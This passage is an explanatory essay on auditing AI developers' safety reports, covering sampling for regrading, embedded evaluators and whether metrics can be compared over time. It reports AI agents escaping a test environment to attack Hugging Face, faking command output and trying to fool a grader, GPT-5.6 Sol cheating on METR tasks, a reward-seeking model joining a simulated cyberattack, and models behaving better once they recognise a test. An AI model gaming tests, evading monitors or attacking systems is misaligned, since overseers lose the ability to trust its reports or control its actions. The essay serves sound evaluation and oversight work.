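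The auditor would then re-read the transcripts of all 12 answers that the developer counted as harmful, plus a sample of the 988 that it passed. That sample would need to be large. If the developer's grader had missed four harmful answers, enough to push the rate over the limit, the chance that a random sample of m answers contains none of them is roughly (1 − m/988)⁴. For a sample of 100, that is about 65%, so the auditor would probably miss all four. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, it would have to read about 520. In a test this small, it would make sense to read all 988. In a larger one, the auditor could concentrate on borderline answers, where graders make most of their mistakes.

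The auditor could also run the test again, which would help expose large errors, such as filters accidentally left on, but would be less useful for small ones. Two honest runs of 1,000 independent prompts at a true rate of 1.2% will differ by chance, with a standard error of √2 × 0.34, or about 0.49 percentage points. After a first result of 1.2%, a second anywhere between about 0.2% and 2.2% would be unsurprising. When the difference is small, someone has to decide which figure should stand, and that decision is itself open to dispute.

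None of these checks would reveal that the developer had run the test several times and published the best result. Suppose the true rate is 1.5% and the developer runs the test five times. The lowest of the five results will be about 1.1% on average, well below the limit. Every transcript in the published run would be genuine and correctly graded. To find the other four runs, the auditor needs the company's logs and computing records. A developer could make this easier by registering each test before running it, as scientists do with experiments. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same for the auditor's own tests.

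Finally, the auditor would check whether the report's results support its conclusions. An accurate figure of 1.2% is enough to support "the observed rate was below our limit", but "the risk is low" needs further argument about who might use the 12 answers and for what. Some claims may be too vague to check this way. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, objects that many safety claims cannot be verified for this reason.

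The company would see a draft and could correct factual errors. Its objections would be published with the auditor's responses.

### Procedure and risk

An auditor can give an opinion on whether a company ran its tests as described, counted correctly and followed its own release rules. The auditor can also give a separate opinion on whether the company is right about the danger. In the invented example, an auditor could confirm the 12 harmful answers and still think the 1.5% limit was far too generous.

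Anthropic separates external review of its compliance from external review of risk. About once a year, it commissions a third party to check whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy, and it specifies that this review does not cover "substantive outcomes". The external reviewers of its Risk Reports comment on the level of risk itself. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes a methodology review, which falls between these two and has outsiders assess how the company evaluates and interprets risk.

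An auditor's opinion on procedure is easier to defend than one on risk, because it can be checked against records, while an opinion on risk depends on a science that many of its practitioners consider weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings of the test. Anthropic's experience with Hacker-Opus, a reward-seeking model (one that pursues high scores instead of the intended task), supports his point. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in the model, although it was very willing to join a simulated cyberattack. An auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic ran those tests exactly as described without making readers any safer.

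A clean opinion on procedure could do harm if the public mistook it for one on risk. The simplest protection is for the auditor to state at the top of its report which opinion it is giving and at what level of assurance.

### External review under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's current policy requires a full external review of a Risk Report only when the report both covers a "highly capable" model and has a "significantly redacted" public version.

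The first condition holds only if Anthropic has concluded either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that the pace of AI progress has about doubled, probably in part because of automated research. The second condition holds if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether the company's conclusions were right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can determine that this is the case.

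Together, the conditions make sense if a review is meant to replace public scrutiny that redactions prevent. But they don't help a reader who wants someone to check the numbers in a report that Anthropic has published in full. The Trust can ask for a review in other cases, but that review may be private.

A reviewing organisation, its individual reviewers and everyone above them in the organisation may have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also may not have family, romantic or household ties to Anthropic's staff. Anthropic also wants to avoid teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. It chooses the reviewers itself, after consulting its board and with the Trust's approval.

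Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They assess the reasoning, say where they disagree, and judge whether the redactions in the public version were justified. They may not reveal confidential information, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

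On paper, this is a generous set of freedoms. The weak point is how rarely the company has to grant them.

### Evaluators inside the company

A reviewer who receives a finished report sees only what the company chose to include. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead that independent evaluators work in a developer's offices, with about the same access as an employee who assesses similar risks. They could test live systems, interview staff and read internal records, then compare what they find. If a document describes a monitor as covering all AI agents, an evaluator could check this with the engineer who maintains it and try to get past the monitor.

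Other industries already have on-site inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. On-site audits can also be safer for the AI company, because sensitive material stays on its own devices instead of being sent over the internet to an evaluator with weaker security.

The paper lists four options for publication: nothing, a bare statement that an assessment took place, a summary, or a detailed report. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether the redactions affected the conclusions. They also mention an exit clause that would limit a developer's legal exposure by letting it withdraw before the findings came out. Such a clause would undo much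 of the benefit, because a company could end any assessment that was going badly and the public would read only the others.

### An industry standards body

External review and embedded assessment both depend on an agreement between one company and one evaluator. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body in July 2026. Such a body could set the same terms for everyone, so a company could not seek out the most lenient auditor.

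An oversight body could supervise auditors rather than carry out audits itself. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. It would be a nonprofit that writes standards, subject to final government approval, inspects auditors' work and can withdraw their accreditation. Anthropic has endorsed the general idea in its policy, suggesting that independent bodies could review developers' safety arguments and enforce quality on a voluntary basis until there is regulation.

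Such a body would take time to build, and standards that take years to revise would lag behind models that change in months. If the companies ran it, they would be writing the rules for their own inspection. The existing AEF-1 standard, a modest start, comes instead from a group of evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum.

### What reviewers have found

METR has completed most of the known reviews. Its objection to the February Risk Report was about the support for a conclusion, so the objection would stand even if all of Anthropic's figures were accurate.

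In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, this was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one that would have been very hard to spot without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Although only one person tested part of one system, this is the best evidence so far for independent audit, because public disclosure would not have let outsiders find a flaw that the company itself had missed.

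The second embedded assessment followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research planned two days at OpenAI and ended up with six. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, who found the agents' output often wrong or overconfident. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

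These reviews have tested arguments and systems, which may well be more urgent, but none appears to have involved the routine work described above, such as re-grading a developer's transcripts or searching its logs for unreported runs. The claim that audits would make published percentages more reliable still rests on analogy with other industries.

### Promises and contracts since September

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators with continuing access, company laptops and desks in its offices. They would be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised evaluators "employee-like access".

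In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with negotiations between AI companies and outside evaluators, who said that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, mainly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but did not seek approval over whole texts. That same month, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's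 *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

On November 16, OpenAI announced its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

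Transluce's assignment comes closest to an audit of safety metrics, and its terms are public. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and a large number of transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves each staff member and can request redactions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is not comparable to an employee's.

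One restriction is particularly awkward because it covers the models for which reporting between releases matters most. Transluce will work with at least one internal-only model but may not publish any results about such models. It can report those results only to OpenAI's side. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety decisions. Reporting to the committee is better than having no one read the findings, but the public won't learn what they are.

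Under its terms, Apollo may publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Employees not on an approved list can approach the assessors, who must then involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors also lack access to the company's internal Slack messages, and that outsiders discover their blind spots by talking to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

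In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that the partners are credible and the projects worthwhile, but that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He concludes that Altman has not kept his September promise. His description of the pilots seems right. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether the pilots' limits were temporary.

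The evaluators' main defence is the right to disclose the limits on their work. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors count it against a company when it withholds evidence without a good reason, as financial auditors can. This works only if the auditor can publish its conclusion and can afford to lose the client.

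### Money, people and time

An auditor's independence depends on who pays. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, and that Anthropic will fund the work directly. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. The conflict-of-interest rules for reviews of Risk Reports may not apply to Faculty, whose job is separate from those reviews, but Accenture would have trouble meeting the spirit of those rules. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

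Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from computing power, equipment and workspace. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Transluce still has an incentive to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which will decide whether there is a second assessment and how much Transluce sees. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist AI auditor could hardly stay below that. One alternative is for all developers to contribute to a fund and for someone else to choose the auditor.

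Qualified auditors are scarce, and many experts own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly and let other specialists contribute if they disclose their holdings. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed preventing an evaluator embedded at one of them from working at another at the same time, to protect their secrets. That is understandable, but it would shrink the pool of evaluators further. Embedded work may also draw staff away from testing models before release, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge.

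The last difficulty is speed. A level 2 audit takes months, and Anthropic has been launching new models every few weeks, so an auditor who started afresh with each model would never catch up. The usual reply is that auditors should examine the company's testing process, which changes more slowly than its models, and stay involved continuously so that they don't have to relearn the systems each time. But a sound process can still produce a wrong result for a new model, so somebody also has to check at least some of the numbers each time.

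For scheduled reports, part of that checking could fit into the 30 days that Anthropic already allows between the coverage date and publication. That is about 21 working days, just over the 20 that AEF-1 gives as a common minimum for independent work. In that time, an auditor already inside the company could match the models, search the logs for missing runs and re-grade the transcripts. The auditor could give its opinion on the level of risk later.

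## The case for publishing evidence before standard metrics

Audits work best on claims specific enough to be proven false. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies make few such claims about loss of control, the danger that advanced AI systems will act against people who can no longer stop them. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She thinks it is too early to debate how to verify company claims, because companies have not published enough evidence for anyone to know what those claims should be.

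Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made a model better behaved or only taught it to do well on those tests. Cotra adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about loss of control. An auditor could therefore confirm everything a company says without addressing the main question. Her objection applies less to narrow results that an auditor can check, such as the invented example of 12 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts.

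Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more evidence by forming and testing hypotheses about risk, as scientists do, and to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but they could judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves. She thinks the industry will probably need shared technical standards, enforced internationally, but that nobody can write them without a common understanding of the present risk and of how well current precautions work.

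### What openness would achieve

Cotra expects three benefits from this "evidence transparency". One is that companies could learn from each other's safety work. Legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to exchange details privately, so researchers at one company learn about another's methods mainly from its papers, system cards and risk reports. These seldom contain enough detail for the researchers to reproduce a technique on their own systems and see whether it works.

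Scientists outside the companies could also help set standards, which they can hardly do now because they know too little. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but would gain much less than company employees from faster development, so Cotra expects them to strike a different balance between safety and speed.

Finally, readers could judge the evaluators. If an investigator spends a month inside a company and publishes only a verdict of "low risk", readers can't tell whether the work was any good. Requiring investigators to show their evidence and methods makes weak work harder to hide, so a company gains less from choosing a friendly one.

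Companies will probably be most resistant to sharing methods, because they regard a description detailed enough for a competitor to copy as a trade secret. Judging an evaluator requires less detail, and the sample, the method and the limits are often enough.

Cotra concedes that investigators have limited time and must negotiate redactions to protect intellectual property. She co-wrote METR's report on the Hugging Face attack and thinks it came fairly close to her ideal, but it left out the investigators' prompts and code. Her September proposal would require much less disclosure than a scheme she had discussed earlier in *Total research transparency would be nice*, under which everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code, and run the same experiments.

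### Risk reports and safety cases

The type of document a developer publishes also affects what evidence it discloses. In a safety case, a developer argues that a system is safe enough for a particular use and supports the argument with evidence. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the method's use for driverless cars, where a company explains how it decided that a vehicle could go on public roads without a human driver. *Safety Cases* (2024) applied the idea to advanced AI because earlier calls for evidence of safety had not specified what that evidence should look like.

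Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, by Ryan Greenblatt, recommends risk reports that collect all the significant evidence about current and near-future catastrophic risk at one company. A report covers incidents, security failures, mistakes, broken commitments, the views of staff, and risks that nobody has enough evidence to rule out. It doesn't have to state how high the risk is.

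Greenblatt worries about how writing a safety case affects researchers, whose job is to find reasons why the model is safe and who face pressure to make the company look good. He also expects the company to go ahead even if they fail. A risk report is supposed to set out the strongest arguments on both sides, so a disturbing incident should be included and does not undermine the document. Its writers may still face pressure to play things down. Greenblatt also suspects that a company would share less bad news internally if an outsider on the premises might put it in a public report.

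Anthropic's reports lend his argument some support. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, presented their assessment as practice for possible future obligations, and published it with an internal review and a review by METR. The section titles thezvi lists from the August 2026 report include direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. A company writing purely in its own defence might have left these out. But Anthropic also argues for a conclusion in its reports, so they are partly safety cases. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed up METR's October review as questioning the methodology while affirming that risk is low. A reader who saw only the rating would have missed that disagreement.

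Greenblatt raises the objection that his proposal excuses developers from their responsibility to show that it is safe to proceed. Evidence will be sparse, and companies can hide it or avoid looking for it. A risk report with little evidence of danger would then suggest that the company can continue, even where a failed safety case would suggest that it should stop.

He agrees that the burden of proof lies with developers, but he predicts that they would write bad safety cases and that criticism of them would not lead anyone to take strong action. As a compromise, he proposes that developers include a safety case in the risk report, where others can criticise it, and announce when they can no longer make a convincing one. This reply would be weaker if the document went to a regulator that could block a model over a poor safety case, because developers would then have a good reason to write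 better ones.

### METR's Hugging Face report

The best available example of evidence transparency is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Cotra and Greenblatt both helped write. Its first page states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators list the seven questions they agreed with OpenAI, the dates they could examine (June 26 to July 13), and what they did not investigate, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation should look for the causes of the behaviour. That could take weeks or months, so a narrower report can give the public basic facts sooner.

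The investigators relied mainly on over 70,000 messages and files that AI agents had left on an improvised message board, and on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They published counts, charts, extracts and an appendix on methods, but neither source in full. The appendix describes twelve automated searches of the transcripts, and in it the investigators say they lacked time to make much use of three of them.

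The detail in METR's appendix lets readers check its conclusions. METR drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. It found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more, and concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The 95% confidence interval for 99 out of 100, by Wilson's method, is about 94.6% to 99.8%, so "well over" is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports. The rows of METR's table also add up to 101, perhaps because one message appears under two headings. Neither point changes the findings, but readers could not have noticed either if METR had published only its conclusion.

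Stating the limits also improved the evidence. METR warned in a draft that its first 285 or so transcripts covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the check, estimated the share at roughly 30%, and invited the investigators back to study a much fuller set.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had contained over 100. METR paraphrased others in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some context about the main model's training and use. The investigators disclosed that they had used about $400,000 worth of free computing and did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said this had influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stood by their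 conclusions.

Cotra seems too generous in saying that a careful reader's interpretation of the report is about as good as her own. Readers can follow METR's reasoning from the extracts to the conclusions, but they can't check how it chose the extracts. The investigators usually found passages with the help of AI agents running on a model that had taken part in the attack. METR warned that this model may have described the behaviour too charitably. A random sample of transcripts, with sensitive details removed, would have let readers check the selection.

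Even so, readers used the report much as Cotra hoped. On the forum LessWrong, commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised its narrow scope and OpenAI's power to redact, and asked whether METR could have used another company's model for the analysis. One refused to call the report independent because METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Another thought it much better than having only OpenAI's account. Most of the facts behind the criticism came from METR's own description of its limits.

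Raw records can also be false. METR found that agents had faked the output of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts, mostly in small experiments. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems may cover up what they have done.

### What has to stay private

Some evidence is too dangerous to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biological tests sorts information into three tiers. The brief reflects preliminary thinking among the industry group's member companies.

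| Who can see it | What it includes |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, models tested, harmless example tasks, main findings, limitations |
| Trusted experts, companies and government agencies | Full descriptions of how an attack might work, detailed methods and interpretation, techniques for improving a model's performance |
| The developer and others directly responsible for safety | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private test sets |

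Some information can change tiers depending on the result. If a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Some experts want greater openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can examine the claim. These rules are sensible, but they mean the public gets less information as the danger grows. Readers who know the rules can treat a section that has become vaguer as a possible sign of a bad result.

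The middle tier includes elicitation techniques, although many of the experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted them public. As a compromise, a developer could publish how many hours its testers spent. Even that would help readers judge a low score.

Evidence about loss of control rarely contains instructions for making a weapon, so trade secrets are the bigger obstacle to publishing it. Redwood Research proposes that each company publish a policy of redacting only very dangerous information and intellectual property with little bearing on risk. Outside reviewers would check whether the company had followed the policy and whether its redactions hid important evidence.

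Another possibility is an enclave, a secure environment where outsiders can work with sensitive data without taking it away. Carly Tryens, quoted in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), describes this as a middle ground between sharing everything and sharing nothing. An enclave would help an auditor, but other scientists would still have to accept the auditor's judgement. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) listed public and non-public evidence separately, so readers could at least see where they were relying on METR's word.

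Test questions also need protection, because once they are on the internet they can enter the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. Publishing the grading method can cause problems too. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had read the paper describing the ExploitGym test and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained their answers. According to METR, OpenAI wasn't running that check, but the agents put enormous effort into trying to fool it. A developer can publish a harmless example question and keep the rest private until it retires them.

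### Figures and evidence in one report

It is hard to tell whether safety is improving from evidence without consistently defined figures. METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but readers can't compare that number with next quarter's findings, because the next investigation will cover a different event and different data. A company that searches harder will also find more misbehaviour and may look worse than a careless competitor. To correct for this, readers need metrics for how many cases the company examined and how thoroughly it looked.

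Investigators can make companies easier to compare by studying several at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It used the same window for all four companies, February 16 to March 16. To show change over time, METR would have to repeat the assessment with nearly the same questions.

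Few people can digest this much evidence. METR's report on a single incident runs to at least 80 pages, and its AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that the investigators struggled to check. Anthropic's August report is longer still. *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post commenting on that report, mostly covers only one of its three threat models. Most customers and legislators will rely on somebody else's summary and want a few numbers they can follow.

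Hindustan Times' *Companies need to prove their safety measures work* illustrates a problem with standard metrics using Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people treat it as a target. If a company must publish the same five scores every quarter, its staff will have a reason to improve the scores whether or not the models become safer.

A scheduled report can still include both figures and evidence. It could begin with a page or two of figures, followed by the evidence for each. For the hypothetical 1.2%, the developer would give the two counts, the subject of each harmful answer and the grader's reason for failing it. Auditors would see the full text of answers too dangerous to publish. Someone outside the company would choose a random sample of the 988 passed answers, and the developer would publish it after removing anything hazardous. For loss of control,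 the evidence would come first, and the figures could be simple counts, such as how many agent runs the company monitored and how many alerts a person investigated.

Companies can also standardise how they explain their tests before they standardise the tests themselves. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions STREAM, a standard for what companies should disclose to show that their evaluations are rigorous. STREAM has so far focused on chemical and biological weapons. With a similar standard for loss of control, two companies could use different tests and still answer the same questions about samples, grading and limits.

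No one could repeat an investigation as large as METR's every quarter for every risk. Instead, a company could examine one question in depth in each report, such as whether its monitoring works, and publish only the short set of figures for the others. It should also keep old evidence available. When METR (2026) updated its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, it published both versions and explained the differences. If companies did the same, readers in June could still see what evidence a company had relied on in March.

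## Whether safety metrics can be compared from one report to the next

Suppose the developer in the invented example reports 12 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts in March and 8 in June. The fall from 1.2% to 0.8% could be luck, even if the model is no safer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 9,700 prompts in each report.

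More prompts won't make two results comparable if the tests measured different things, counted failures differently or covered models in different configurations. The June model may also have recognised the test and behaved better because of it. Each of these problems has already affected published results.

### What a score is supposed to measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people take its score to mean. Anthropic's guidance *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as distinct from its capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

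Refusal rates are a good example of weak construct validity. A model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect refusal score, but a person in crisis needs sympathy and directions to human help. According to Ryan, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests in biology and cybersecurity while withholding the operational details. A simple count of refusals would record such an answer as a failure to refuse. A refusal rate can therefore fall because the model gives better answers.

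Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* recommends counting both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals as failures, and stating exactly what counts as a pass. The company's results for Claude Mythos Preview, which hugobowne summarises in *Section 8*, include a measure closer to this standard. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Mythos Preview responded appropriately 94% of the time, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6, a difference that readers could not have worked out from the two models' refusal rates.

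Longer test conversations are more realistic because people often obtain harmful information gradually. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam, step by step, as an attempt to find a partner for a recently widowed relative. The model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate, which is sensible but makes the score depend on the length of the conversation. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being inappropriate, the model fails 4.9% of five-reply conversations and 9.6% of ten-reply ones. Anthropic also uses another AI model to play the user, so upgrading that model could change the tested model's score.

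Scores also depend on the mix of questions, as the prompts about illegal substances showed for Fable 5.1. On a harder set without such prompts, Mythos Preview gave harmless responses 99.14% of the time, about the same as other models, and hugobowne attributes the similarity to the lack of those prompts.

Even a valid failure rate does not measure how much harm occurs. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of safety benchmarks reduce results to pass or fail and ignore severity. If one model gives twelve dangerous answers on a test and the next model gives only the eight most dangerous of them, the failure rate has fallen by a third but the danger has fallen by less than that.

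### Three time horizons for one model

METR's 50% time horizon is one of the most widely used measures of AI progress. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). A model with a ten-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person ten hours.

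To calculate the time horizon, METR gives the model tasks for which it has estimated how long a skilled person would take. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR uses over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR then fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the curve gives the model's chance of success as 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the task length at which the model's chance of success is one half.

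In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

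| How METR counted a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The standard rule counts only honest work as success, so it will underestimate Sol's ability if the model could have properly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. Counting cheating as success overestimates that ability, because finding the answer to a week-long problem is much easier than solving it.

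Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so it had to extend the curve well beyond the remaining evidence. The top of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

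For a regular series, keeping the same rule is not enough. Under the standard rule, Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, so a reader might conclude that progress had stalled. But if newer models cheat more on long tasks, their scores can stay flat while their abilities grow. The result also depends on how much of the cheating METR detects, and METR believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can influence how often models cheat. (It has also had to correct earlier figures in the series for unrelated technical reasons.)

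METR did well to publish all three calculations. A regular report should include the cheating rate next to the time horizon, along with the horizon under at least one other rule. Readers can compare the figure with earlier ones when the results under different rules are similar, but they can't do so here because the highest estimate was at least 24 times the lowest.

### Results with and without safeguards

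A model's configuration can change a result just as much. Pre-mitigation results come from testing a model without some or all of its safeguards, and post-mitigation results come from testing it with them. Fable 5.1, for example, had harmful response rates of 5.33% and 0.47% in two different settings.

A developer should report results both with and without safeguards. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 5% of prompts without safeguards and its successor to 15%, while both give harmful answers to 0.5% with safeguards on. The company now depends on its safeguards much more heavily, because they have to stop about 97% of the harmful answers instead of 90%. If someone steals the new model, or the company leaves the filters off, as Anthropic did for its contractors for eleven months, the relevant figure is the 15% measured without safeguards.

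The pre-mitigation figure can mislead too, because most users never encounter the unprotected model. A company that improves its filters could make its product much safer without improving that figure. It would also be wrong to compare the 5% in one report with the 0.5% in the next and call the difference progress.

Developers now disclose more than they used to about which model version and safeguards were tested, but not uniformly. Anthropic reports the harmless response rate with and without safeguards, but it ran ExploitBench with all safeguards off. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one. Sometimes the outside tester gets a different model from the one released. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that METR received an early version of Anthropic's Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than the version released as Mythos 5.2. METR's results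 may therefore be more informative about the company's internal risk, but they don't describe the released model.

Measurements of safeguards can also be hard to compare between reports. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the stronger classifier is the standard of comparison, the 78% could fall if Anthropic improved that classifier, even if self-assessment worked as well as before. Each new Claude model also assesses its own conversations, so a new release changes both the safeguard and the behaviour it is supposed to catch.

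The harness adds still more variation. On ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games, one OpenAI model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that each step from a single model to a system and then to several interacting agents adds many more sources of variance.

### Models that recognise a test

In Anthropic's sandbox test, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 21% for Mythos 5.1 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 also remarked more often that it might be in a test, which could explain some of the fall.

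Let a be the share of scenarios that the model recognises as tests, r its misbehaviour rate in those scenarios, and u its misbehaviour rate in the rest. The observed rate is ar + (1 − a)u. Readers mostly want to know u, because it better predicts the model's behaviour in real use.

These examples assume that neither model misbehaves when it recognises a test. If Mythos 5.1 recognised none of the scenarios and both models misbehaved in 21% of those they didn't recognise, Mythos 5.2 would have to recognise about 85% of the scenarios to bring its observed rate down to 3.1%. If recognition instead rose from 20% to 50%, the misbehaviour rate in unrecognised scenarios would have fallen from about 26% to about 6%. The improvement would be real, but roughly fourfold rather than the nearly sevenfold drop in the published figures.

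These recognition rates are invented, and the true ones are hard to measure because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether Claude models would sabotage safety research. Without extended reasoning, an early version of Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. But when the testers asked the models directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better at telling tests from ordinary use, so counting remarks alone would have wrongly suggested that it was less aware.

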